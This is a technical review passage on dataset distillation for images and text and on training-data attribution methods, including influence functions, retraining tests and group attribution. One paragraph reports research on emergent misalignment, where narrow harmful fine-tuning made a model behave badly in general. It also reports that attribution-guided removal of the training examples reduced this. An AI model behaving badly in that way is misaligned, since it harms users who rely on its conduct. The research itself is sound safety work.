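Dataset distillation has stayed with small models and datasets because improving a synthetic example requires working out how it would affect training, and because text, unlike an image, can't be changed in small steps. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation*, found no method that distilled text using a model with more than 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the methods they reviewed dealt only with classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

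### Optimising data around a training run

Distillation is a two-level problem. The inner level trains a model on the synthetic set S, and the outer level changes S so that the trained model has a lower loss on the real dataset 𝒟:

$$\min_S\ L\big(\mathcal{D}, \theta^*(S)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(S) = \arg\min_\theta L(S,\theta).$$

The metagradient methods adjust the weights of existing examples. Distillation adjusts the content of the examples, such as every pixel of an image.

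*Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) reduced the inner level to a single step of gradient descent. The method samples initial parameters and a batch of real images, takes one training step on the synthetic images, and measures the loss on the real ones. It then uses the gradient of that loss to update the synthetic images and the step's learning rate, and repeats the process.

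In the one-parameter model with loss ½(θ − z)², if the real data are 2, 4 and 9, the best θ is their mean, 5. If θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, a step on one synthetic example s moves θ to 0.5s, so the best s is 10. But if θ starts at 4, the same example moves it to 7, further from 5 than it was. With a learning rate of 1 and s = 5, the step reaches 5 from any starting point. For linear regression with D input features, however, Wang, Torralba and colleagues prove that one step reaches the best parameters from every starting point only with at least D synthetic examples.

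In its best-known result, "Dataset Distillation" (Wang et al., 2018) compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into ten synthetic images. A small network trained on these ten classified 94% of the test images correctly, compared with 99% after training on the full set. But the ten images worked only for a network with one particular set of starting parameters. When the starting parameters were random and not known in advance, training on 100 synthetic images gave 80% accuracy.

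With more inner steps, the program has to propagate derivatives back through all of them. This process, called unrolled differentiation, takes a lot of memory. Most later methods replace the outer objective with one that is easier to compute.

### Matching gradients

By TracIn's formula, a small step on the synthetic data lowers the real loss most when the synthetic and real gradients point the same way. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, turned this into a distillation method. *AST* (2023) gives the objective as

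$$\min_S\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t} D\big(\nabla L_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta_t),\ \nabla L_S(\theta_t)\big)\right],$$

where D is a distance such as one minus the cosine similarity. CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH have a similar aim but can choose only among real examples.

The outer loop starts a new network from random parameters. The inner loop alternates between changing the synthetic data to bring its gradients closer to those of the real data and training the network for a few steps. This matches the gradients at many stages of training, usually separately for each class.

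The program has to store only one network, two gradients and the intermediate results from computing the synthetic gradient, and can discard all the earlier steps. But each update still takes a second derivative, because the program differentiates the distance between the two gradients with respect to the synthetic data. Small mismatches between the gradients can also add up when a model trains on the synthetic data for many steps.

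### Matching stored training runs

Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, address this build-up of errors by matching the result of many steps. They first train 200 networks on the real data and save the parameters after every epoch. They call these runs expert trajectories. Each distillation update loads a saved state θ*ₜ, trains a copy of it for N steps on the synthetic data, and compares the result with the state the expert reached after M steps on real data, where M is much larger than N:

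$$\frac{\lVert \hat\theta_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M}\rVert^2}{\lVert \theta^*_{t} - \theta^*_{t+M}\rVert^2}.$$

If an expert moved a single parameter from 2 to 5 and the copy reached 4, this loss would be 1/9. The program then backpropagates through all N steps to improve the synthetic images, so it has to keep the intermediate results of every step in memory.

The expert runs also took up disk space, about 60 megabytes each for CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, or 12 gigabytes for 200 runs. Training all 200 experts took only eight GPU-hours, because the networks were tiny.

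Networks trained on the distilled images reached 46.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one image per class and 71.5% with 50. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, ten images per class gave 63.0%, compared with 87.4% for the full data. The images also worked less well for training kinds of network other than the one used for distillation. With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, that kind reached 64.3%, while a VGG network reached 50.3%, a ResNet 46.4% and AlexNet 34.2%.

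TESLA, a version of trajectory matching that uses less memory, still takes nearly 20 hours to distil CIFAR-100 to ten images per class, according to *CaO2* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Cazenavette and colleagues needed about 2.4 GPU-minutes to train one expert, so on similar hardware 20 hours would be enough to train about 500 networks on the full dataset. Other variants, described in *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), make the expert trajectories flatter or straighter, or vary the length of the stretch they match. These changes make the matching more stable but keep the method's basic structure.

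Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching*, object that imitating the steps of training doesn't guarantee the same final model. Their method estimates how the final parameters would change if all the real data were removed, and how they would change if the synthetic data were added. It then minimises

$$\big\lVert \mathcal{I}_{-\mathcal{D}} + \mathcal{I}_{+S}\big\rVert,$$

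so that the two changes cancel out. The estimates come from saved checkpoints and products of Hessians with gradients, and need no inverse. With ten images per class on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, accuracy reached 31.5%, which was 4.7 points above NCFM, an earlier method.

The theory behind this is weaker than the results. Linear influence estimates are accurate for small changes to the data, but here they are used to estimate the effect of removing the whole dataset. The paper's bound on the error also grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps makes the bound about 16 times as large. Tan and colleagues also distilled pairs of images and captions, but these experiments don't show whether the method would work for training a language model.

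### Matching features

Distribution matching drops the inner training altogether. Zhao and Bilen (2023), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, pass the real and synthetic images through many different networks, usually with random parameters, and make their average features agree:

$$\min_S\ \mathbb{E}_\psi \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\psi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S}[\psi(s)] \big\rVert^2.$$

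Here ψ(x) is the list of features that a network computes for an image. Each update needs only forward passes and one backward pass to the synthetic images, without second derivatives. Memory holds one network and its intermediate results.

Distribution matching ignores the classification loss, and very different data can have the same average features. Two real examples with feature values of 0 and 10 have the same mean as two synthetic ones with values of 5. With ten images per class on Tiny ImageNet, Cazenavette and colleagues reached 23.2% accuracy with trajectory matching, compared with 12.9% for distribution matching. *TGDD* (2025) combines the two methods by taking features from networks at different stages of training on the real data. It reports competitive results even with one stored training run instead of 200.

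### How SRe2L reached ImageNet

SRe2L separates the two levels. It first trains a single network, the teacher, on the real data. It then adjusts the synthetic images until the teacher assigns them to the right classes and their features have the same statistics as the real data. The teacher's batch normalisation layers already store these statistics, as the mean and variance of each feature over the training set. Finally, the teacher gives each synthetic image several soft labels, each of which gives a probability for every class instead of one correct answer. SRe2L never trains a new network inside the loop, so its computation no longer depends on how long such a network would train.

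However, this procedure doesn't test whether a new network would learn well from the images. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute SRe2L's limited accuracy to this unsuitable objective and to creating the images and labels separately. Images optimised this way can also lose fine detail, so some later methods mix parts of real photographs back in. In *Fixed Anchors Are Not Enough*, Li, Gou and colleagues (2026) choose a suitable real image at each stage and blend it with the synthetic one. With 50 images per class, about 4% of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 64.3% accuracy, 3.1 points above the previous best.

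For image datasets, a good generator may be a better starting point than optimisation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that on ImageWoof (ten dog breeds from ImageNet), random samples from a pretrained diffusion model gave much higher accuracy than SRe2L's images and took less time to produce, not counting the time to train the diffusion model.

SRe2L's method doesn't carry over directly to language models. Most of these models normalise each token's features separately, so they store no averages over the training data for synthetic text to match.

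### Why text is harder

Tokens are discrete, so a program can't make the word "Paris" slightly more like "Warsaw" in the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token therefore has no direct use.

The first methods for text avoided this problem by optimising token embeddings instead. Embeddings can change gradually, but the optimised ones rarely match those of real words. *DiLM* (Maekawa, Kosugi and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of replacing each optimised embedding with the nearest real token. The test used SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. BERT trained on five distilled examples per class reached 89.6% accuracy when the examples were left as embeddings, but only 50.2%, no better than guessing, when they were converted to words. Training on all 67,300 real examples gave 92.7%.

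Without this conversion, distilled embeddings are useful only for the model that produced them. Another model represents the same words with different vectors, often of a different length, so a developer couldn't distil a corpus with a small model and then use the embeddings to train a large one.

### DiLM

DiLM trains a language model to write the synthetic examples, which avoids having to change the text directly. A version of GPT-2 with 128 million parameters writes examples for each class, and BERT-base learns from them. The program compares the gradient of a batch of real examples with a weighted sum of the gradients of the generated ones. Each generated text's weight is its probability under GPT-2, divided by the total for the batch:

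$$a_i = \frac{p_\phi(\tilde x_i)}{\sum_j p_\phi(\tilde x_j)}.$$

These weights depend smoothly on GPT-2's parameters φ, so the program can adjust φ to make texts more likely if they improve the match.

The loops are long even for models of this size. Maekawa and colleagues restarted BERT 2,000 times, updated GPT-2 ten times per restart, and trained BERT for 20 steps after each update. In total, GPT-2 was updated 20,000 times and BERT was trained for 400,000 steps. Ordinary training on SST-2 for three epochs with batches of 64 takes about 3,200 steps. To reduce the computation, they matched gradients only in BERT's last layer.

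With 20 examples per class, DiLM reached 80.3% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 79.8% for representative real examples chosen by clustering and 70.3% for random ones. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, DiLM reached 48.7%, compared with 45.3% for the clustered examples, 40.1% for random ones and 86.7% for the full dataset. DiLM's texts also worked for models other than BERT, including XLNet, which has a different architecture, and a larger version of BERT.

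### Readable text by gradient matching

*Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents GRADMM, which needs no separately trained generator. GRADMM alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the embeddings of the synthetic texts to bring their gradient closer to that of the real data. The second replaces each embedding with the nearest of the 200 tokens that are most likely at that position under the language model. Restricting the choice to these 200 tokens keeps the text readable and raised accuracy on SST-2 from 80.8% to 90.0%.

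GRADMM matches the gradients only at the pretrained parameters, so it doesn't train a model inside the loop. Nguyen and colleagues used Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and three classification datasets of film reviews and tweets. The table shows Phi's accuracy on SST-2 after fine-tuning on different sets of examples. The clustering column gives the results for K-center, which picks real examples that cover the dataset well.

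| Examples | GRADMM | Written by a prompted language model | Real, chosen by clustering | Real, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 73.2% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 20 | 88.3% | 84.1% | 87.9% | 86.3% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% |

The large advantage at five examples almost disappeared at 100, and 1,000 random real examples gave 91.2%. The small sets also didn't reduce training compute, because every model trained for 200 steps with batches of 16, regardless of set size.

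Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B on 20 of the synthetic texts per dataset. The synthetic texts did better than random real examples in five of six cases, the exception being OPT on SST-2 (87.0% against 88.7%). Clustering did better than the synthetic texts for Llama on the tweets (88.5% against 85.8%).

Matching the gradients of all layers took 4.6 hours and 44.6 gigabytes of memory on one H100 GPU. Matching only the last layer's gradients took two hours and 17.3 gigabytes, and accuracy was slightly higher.

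### Distilling a stream without labels

Companies that keep updating a language model collect new text as they go, mostly without labels. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRADMM to this setting. Its method, OLGA, groups texts by clustering or by stored metadata. For each group, it finds the 100 next tokens whose average probability under the model is highest relative to the whole dataset, and uses those tokens' probabilities in place of a label. If the model gives "happy" an average probability four times as high after one group of tweets as after tweets in general, "happy" would probably be among that group's tokens.

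OLGA keeps a memory of five synthetic examples. It distils each new batch to five examples, combines them with the memory, and distils the combined set back to five. The work per batch therefore stays the same however long the stream gets.

On five classification datasets, again with Phi-1.5, OLGA compressed 50 real examples into five. Training on these five gave an average accuracy 10.2 points higher than training on the best selection of five real examples. On streams of data, OLGA's average accuracy over time was 6.6 points higher than that of the best selection method. Despite the paper's title, these experiments involve fine-tuning for classification, not continued pretraining on general text.

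Selection is much faster than distillation. Reducing 1,000 SST-2 examples to five took 622 seconds with the version of GRADMM that uses labels and 4.8 seconds with random selection. Picking 50 examples at random and distilling only those took 436 seconds and raised average accuracy from 82.7% to 86.0%. Distillation's advantage also depends on the limit of five examples, which few developers would need, since a thousand short reviews take up well under a megabyte.

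### What one update would cost with eight billion parameters

Suppose a developer distils text with an eight-billion-parameter model, using a batch of 32 synthetic texts and a batch of 32 real texts in each update. If each text has 512 tokens, each batch has D = 16,384 tokens, and PD, the number of parameters times the tokens per batch, is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴.

Gradient matching takes 12PD operations to compute the two gradients. Differentiating through the synthetic gradient adds two to three times the work of an ordinary backward pass, or 8PD to 12PD. With 50 inner training steps, as in unrolling or trajectory matching, each step takes 6PD for training, 6PD for recomputing the intermediate results and 8PD to 12PD for differentiating through it. The table assumes a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

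| Method | Operations per update | Time on one GPU | Main memory needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 0.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2 seconds | Model (16 GB) |
| Gradient matching | 2.6–3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 7–8 seconds | Model and two gradients (48 GB) |
| 50 inner steps | 130–160 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5–6.6 minutes | 50 saved states (0.8 TB) |

All three also need space for intermediate results. Trajectory matching would need the expert runs as well. Using 200 of them would mean fine-tuning the model 200 times and storing 32 terabytes of half-precision checkpoints, ten from each run.

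A single update is feasible, but distillation needs many. GRADMM's main loop makes 1,500 updates. A distilled set one hundredth the size of the Tülu mixture would contain about 9,400 texts, or 294 batches of 32. Making 1,500 gradient-matching updates to each batch would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, as much as 50 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on the whole mixture. The distilled set would therefore save compute only after replacing the full one in more than 50 one-epoch training runs. With 50 inner steps per update, it would take about 2,500 such runs.

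Measured times also suggest that distilling a small set is feasible. If GRADMM's time and memory grew in proportion to model size, producing fewer than 100 short reviews with an eight-billion-parameter model would take about 28 hours and 274 gigabytes of memory with full gradients, or 12 hours and 106 gigabytes with last-layer gradients only.

### Avoiding second derivatives

Tran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FOSTER*, avoid differentiating through the inner training. They distil data for systems that recommend products based on their descriptions, where a language model has to process the text of every product. FOSTER optimises the synthetic data and the model's parameters together, under the constraint

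$$L(S,\theta) - L(S,\theta_T) \le 0.$$

Here θ_T are the parameters after T ordinary training steps on the synthetic data. The program treats them as fixed, so it needs only first derivatives. The constraint keeps the model about as well trained on the synthetic data as those steps would make it. Without resets, the synthetic data came to suit only the model trained alongside them, so FOSTER regularly resets the parameters to a checkpoint from training on real data. Training on 20 synthetic purchase histories approximated the results of training on the histories of 61,639 game buyers.

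UniDetox, which Ogawa and colleagues describe in their review, compares an ordinary GPT-2 XL with a copy fine-tuned on toxic text. It generates text to which the ordinary model assigns a much higher probability than the copy does. Fine-tuning on this text made several other models less toxic, including a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. UniDetox goes beyond classification, but its text produces a single change in behaviour and doesn't replace a general training set.

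### The other kind of distillation

In most discussions of language models, "distillation" means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Wang, Torralba and colleagues took the word from this older technique, which compresses a model. They described their method as keeping the model fixed and compressing the dataset.

In model distillation, a stronger model writes answers or supplies probabilities, and a weaker model trains on them in the usual way. This requires neither second derivatives nor a training run inside a loop. The resulting dataset can be as large as the developer wants, and it doesn't have to summarise an existing one. Developers do this on a large scale. The Tülu mixture, for example, contains many examples that GPT-4o wrote.

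Prompting a model to write a text also takes far less compute than optimising one. Writing 512 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. Optimising a text of the same length with 1,500 gradient-matching updates on the eight-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1,700 times as many. In GRADMM's experiment on SST-2, the optimised texts were only two points better than the prompted ones at 100 examples.

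The two meanings overlap in some methods. SRe2L, for instance, compresses a dataset but also has a trained teacher label the synthetic images.

### General pretraining

No one appears to have published a result in which a distilled dataset replaced a general pretraining corpus. Maekawa and colleagues left training language models from scratch to future work, and the later text methods fine-tune pretrained models.

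Gradient matching is unusually easy for classification. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues point out that every example of a class trains the model towards the same answer, so the gradients of a whole dataset lie mostly along a few directions. A few synthetic texts can reproduce those directions. By contrast, a pretraining corpus teaches a huge number of unrelated facts and skills, and its gradient changes as the model learns them.

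Nguyen and colleagues' own analysis suggests that matching at a single point wouldn't be enough. If the gradients differ by at most ε at the start, the later difference is at most

$$2\beta\delta + \varepsilon,$$

where β limits the curvature of the loss and δ is the distance the parameters have moved. Fine-tuning moves them only a little. Pretraining starts from random parameters and moves them much further, so the bound says almost nothing about later training.

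A very small set of texts also can't hold enough information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so 100 texts of 512 tokens each carry at most 106 kilobytes in total. If everything else about training is fixed, a model that starts from random parameters can't learn more than that about the original corpus. This is less of a problem for a pretrained model, because a few texts can show it which task to perform with knowledge it already has.

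A distilled corpus of 100 billion tokens, 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, could hold far more. But with 1,500 gradient-matching updates per batch, producing it would take about 50 times as much compute as pretraining once on all ten trillion tokens.

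## Do the affordable approximations find the right training data?

The approximations that are practical to run find relevant training data more often than chance, but their scores only weakly predict the results of retraining. Many of the texts they rank highest look unrelated to the query, but retraining shows that some of these matter more than texts that look relevant.

### Predicting the results of retraining

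Quirke and colleagues compared four methods from their library, Bergson, on a GPT-2 model they fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They scored the training data for 50 test passages and checked the scores against 400 retrained models. The table gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS) and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The last two columns follow from the Pearson correlation, assuming that predictions and outcomes are roughly normally distributed.

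| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation | Variance explained | Pairs of subsets put in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 | 96% | 93% |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 | 19% | 64% |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 | 9% | 60% |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 | 4% | 57% |

About 60% of the time, EK-FAC would correctly pick which of two random subsets of the training data gives the lower loss on a passage, compared with 50% for guessing. TrackStar did worst, but it compressed each layer's gradient to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used full gradients.

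MAGIC may lead partly because it predicts the results of one particular training run, whereas the other methods come closer to estimating an average over runs. But randomness between runs probably explains little of the gap. Vary and colleagues' noise estimate for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text implies that even a perfect prediction of the average would correlate at about 0.85 with the results of single runs.

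A method with a low LDS can still rank the most influential examples correctly. Suppose that ten training examples each have an effect of 1 on the query, that 10,000 others have none, and that a method's scores are correct except for random errors of about 0.1. The ten influential examples would top the ranking. But the errors on the other 10,000 would add up, and the correlation for random subsets would be only about 0.3, close to EK-FAC's result. Such scores would help someone find the few examples that matter most to the query, but they wouldn't reliably predict how the model would turn out with half of its data.

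### Changing the top-ranked examples

Experiments that change only the top-ranked examples have had mixed results. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with one to seven billion parameters to study abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 abstention queries. They then took the 2.5% that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5% that should most discourage it, and retrained the models after deleting each group or doubling its weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, with some in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't help.

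Luo and colleagues then rewrote the responses in the same examples, keeping the instructions, to teach the model either to abstain or to answer. This changed abstention in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did. The ranking had therefore found examples with a special connection to abstention, but it didn't predict the effect of changing those examples' weights, which is what an influence function estimates.

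Deletion worked better when Quirke and colleagues removed the tokens that MAGIC ranked highest for biosecurity questions. They also describe a study by Jaburi and colleagues of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow but harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. Jaburi and colleagues had a language model grade the misaligned answers, traced the graded behaviour back to training examples, and removed those examples. This reduced the misalignment as much as, and sometimes more than, filtering the data with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

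### Tests with a known cause

Removal tests show that the selected examples matter, but not whether the method missed others. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test in which they knew beforehand which sentences were responsible.

1. They choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and find the training sentences that have it. For grammar, they parse the corpus automatically and apply a syntactic filter. For a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they collect every sentence that mentions both Warsaw and Poland. If one of the names is fairly rare in the corpus, they also collect the sentences that mention only that one.
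2. They train one GPT-2-style model on the full corpus and another, with the same starting parameters, on the corpus without those sentences.
3. They keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. A grammar query is a pair of sentences, such as "There are few cars" and the ungrammatical "There are all cars". A fact query is a multiple-choice question, which the model must answer correctly in three different wordings.
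4. They score a sample of about five million training sentences and count how many of the ten highest-ranked have the property.

The main ranking scores each sentence by its influence on the right version of the query minus its influence on the wrong one. This removes effects common to both versions, such as those of the shared words.

The filtering worked well for most of the grammar. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation (negative polarity items) fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It worked much less well for facts. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, and it lost only 261 of these when the supporting sentences were missing. It may have guessed the others from general patterns, or the filter may have missed sentences that refer to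 the same people and places in other ways. Filtering even helped with some questions, such as naming Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, which was easier for a model without Warsaw as a rival answer.

The table shows what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property under the best of three attribution methods. It also shows how BM25, a word-matching search, compared.

| Property | Example | Best attribution method | BM25 |
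|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | "There are few cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Wh-questions | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% | about equal |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | "Paris is in France" | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | "Paris is in France" | up to 26% | lower |

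K-FAC did best on all four constructions. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity without curvature correction was consistently the weakest. These results agree with the Bergson comparison in favouring better curvature correction, although every method in this test used compressed gradients.

The 86% for existential "there" is less impressive than it looks. In the larger models, filtering brought accuracy down to chance for every construction except this one, possibly because the filter missed some sentences, so the list of responsible sentences is less certain. The construction is also common, which makes it easier to find by accident.

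BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, probably because the two sentences in a pair differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself". Subtracting one search from the other leaves a search for "himself", and almost any sentence with that word contains a reflexive. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. Subtracting the search for "Paris is in Germany" from the search for "Paris is in France" leaves only "France", so a sentence about Paris and France scores about the same as any other sentence about France. BM25 did much better on facts when it searched for the correct sentence alone.

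Leaving out the subtraction is also more realistic, because someone investigating a model's answer often has no matching wrong answer to subtract. The attribution methods gave similar rankings without the subtraction for existential "there", wh-questions and facts, but needed it for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### Should an influential text state the fact?

Most of the sentences ranked highest for a fact did not state it. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high rank to scaling all gradients to equal length, which gives a name more weight in a very short text.

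Other studies have also found text search better at retrieving statements of facts. Sindlinger and colleagues report that BM25 outperformed TrackStar in Chang and colleagues' own tests and TracIn in a fine-tuning study by Akyürek and colleagues. Using EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, Ruis and colleagues found supporting documents among the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. In one of Ran and colleagues' retrieval tests, the area under the precision-recall curve for the top five results was 0.98 for BM25 and 0.93 for TrackStar on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

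These tests favour text search because they define the right answer by what a text contains. If "influential" means that removing a text would change the model, the test has to remove texts. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using sentences that don't contain the grammatical construction the model learned. They trained 67-million-parameter models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence on each of 15 constructions. For each construction, they excluded every sentence that contained it and took the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest.

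Retraining without these 60,000 sentences lowered accuracy by 3 to 44 percentage points more than retraining without random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, with a median of about 12 points. This held for every construction and all five starting models. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less. Removing the sentences selected for a construction lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those selected for a different construction lowered it by 0.3 points.

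A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" may therefore help a model learn to use "himself", although Sindlinger and colleagues would class it as a miss in their main count. They acknowledge this, and found that most of the misses for grammar shared some feature with the target construction.

Dai and colleagues found that removing the indirect sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction. They could test this for only five constructions. The result is also less conclusive than it sounds, because they chose the 60,000 sentences at random rather than by influence, and the model could still learn from the direct examples that remained.

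When an engineer wants to know why a model wrongly answered "Paris", BM25 can quickly find a page that states the error. Attribution can also find pages that contributed to the error without stating it.

A training example's gradient can also resemble a query's for reasons that have little to do with the query's subject. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared gradients for the same benchmarks in seven answer formats, using eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Gradients were similar when the answers had the same kind of structure, even across different tasks, and almost perpendicular when the structure differed, even within the same task. The format of a training example does affect what a model learns, so this similarity isn't simply an error, but it could fill the top of a ranking with examples that share only their format with the query.

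### Averaging over parts of a corpus

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) average scores over large categories of documents because they consider the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret. They sorted 5.7 million documents from the pretraining corpus of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 into 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. They scored the documents with TrackStar for four multiple-choice tests and averaged the scores in each category. Most categories contained 10,000 documents, so averaging reduces independent random errors about a hundredfold. It doesn't reduce errors shared by a whole category, such as a bias towards a certain format.

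The category averages for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other three tests, which covered science and social science. The averages for those three correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. Matlin and colleagues conclude that social reasoning draws on different parts of the corpus, with more support from literature and texts about social life.

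One category accounts for much of this pattern. Customer-support texts about literature scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA and below average for the other tests. This category contributes 16²/576, or 44%, of the variance in SocialIQA's averages across the 576 categories. Excluding it would raise the three low correlations to roughly 0.35, still far below 0.76, so the difference doesn't depend on this category alone.

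Matlin and colleagues tested the scores with unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget chosen texts. Within each topic, they compared forgetting the highest-scoring documents with forgetting random ones. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, gives the median difference in accuracy over 72 comparisons per test.

| Test | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting high-scoring documents | 95% confidence interval |
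|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

SocialIQA was the only benchmark on which forgetting the high-scoring documents did clearly more harm than forgetting random ones. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more harm. Both groups in each comparison came from the same topic, so the experiment mainly tests the ranking of documents within a topic. It gives less evidence about whether the averages identify the right topics, which was the purpose of averaging. The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, so few groups could repeat it on another model.

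### When retraining gives a different answer each time

All these tests treat retraining, or a substitute for it, as ground truth, but training noise can hide the effect of a single example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* therefore proposes measuring how an example changes the distribution of possible training outcomes.

The study found training examples that drastically change the distribution of a measurement without necessarily changing its mean. For example, suppose a model gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.5 in every training run. If a certain page is removed from the training data, the probability becomes 0.1 in half of the runs and 0.9 in the other half. The average is still 0.5, but the page affects what the model learns.

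The distributional view also partly justifies influence functions, because they can be derived from it as a limit of unrolled differentiation without assuming that the loss is convex. This helps explain why they can work for neural networks. However, it justifies them as a description of many possible training runs, and a developer usually wants to know about one finished model.

Quirke and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from several training runs, which makes them more accurate, but each extra run adds compute. A tester can also remove more data at once. If removing 100 similar documents has 100 times the effect of removing one, and the noise stays the same, detecting the effect takes one ten-thousandth as many runs.

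### Why adding up scores can fail

Removing many documents at once creates a different difficulty, because most methods predict a group's effect by adding up the scores of its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for every pair of examples in the group. If f is the loss on the query, their estimate of the effect of removing a group S from n examples is

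$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\, u_S, \qquad u_S = \sum_{z\in S} H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. In the second term, H_f is the Hessian of the query's loss. Expanding the second term gives one value for each pair of examples, and this value is positive if the two affect the query in similar ways.

The one-parameter model that estimates a mean shows why this matters. Suppose the data are eight 0s and two 10s, so the mean θ is 2. For the query 0, the loss ½(θ − 0)² is 2. The influence formula predicts that removing one of the 10s changes this loss by −1.6, so the prediction for removing both is −3.2. That would make the loss negative, which is impossible. Adding the pairwise correction, 1.28, brings the prediction to −1.92. The true change is −2, because only 0s remain and the loss falls to 0.

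In tests on six combinations of small models and datasets, the corrected estimate agreed with retraining substantially better than the plain sum did. For language models, Heo, Yun and colleagues report only a test of data selection. With Llama-3.1-8B, their method beat earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks, while standard influence scores did worse than random selection. A likely reason is that the examples with the highest individual scores tend to resemble each other, so a subset made up of them is redundant. The correction lowers the score of a candidate that resembles examples already chosen.

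The corrected formula is still an approximation around the trained parameters, so it can fail when removing a group would change those parameters a lot. *GUDA*, a method for image generators, estimates the effect of a whole group directly. It applies a short unlearning run to the trained model to approximate a model trained without the group.

### Single examples may matter less in larger datasets

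With enough training data, there may be no single example that accounts for a model's output. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise. They built each model from components trained on different parts of the data, so they could completely remove a training image's influence, without retraining, by switching off every component trained on it. They then regenerated a picture from the same random noise and measured how much it changed. They repeated this for every training image and used the largest change as a measure of how attributable the generated picture was.

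Across 24 models trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, attributability fell as the training set grew, approximately following a power law. The same decline appeared when Dai and Gifford left out all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. In one experiment with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same no matter which part of the training data was left out. To check that the models' unusual design hadn't caused the decline, Dai and Gifford also retrained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch. Attributability again fell when the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images.

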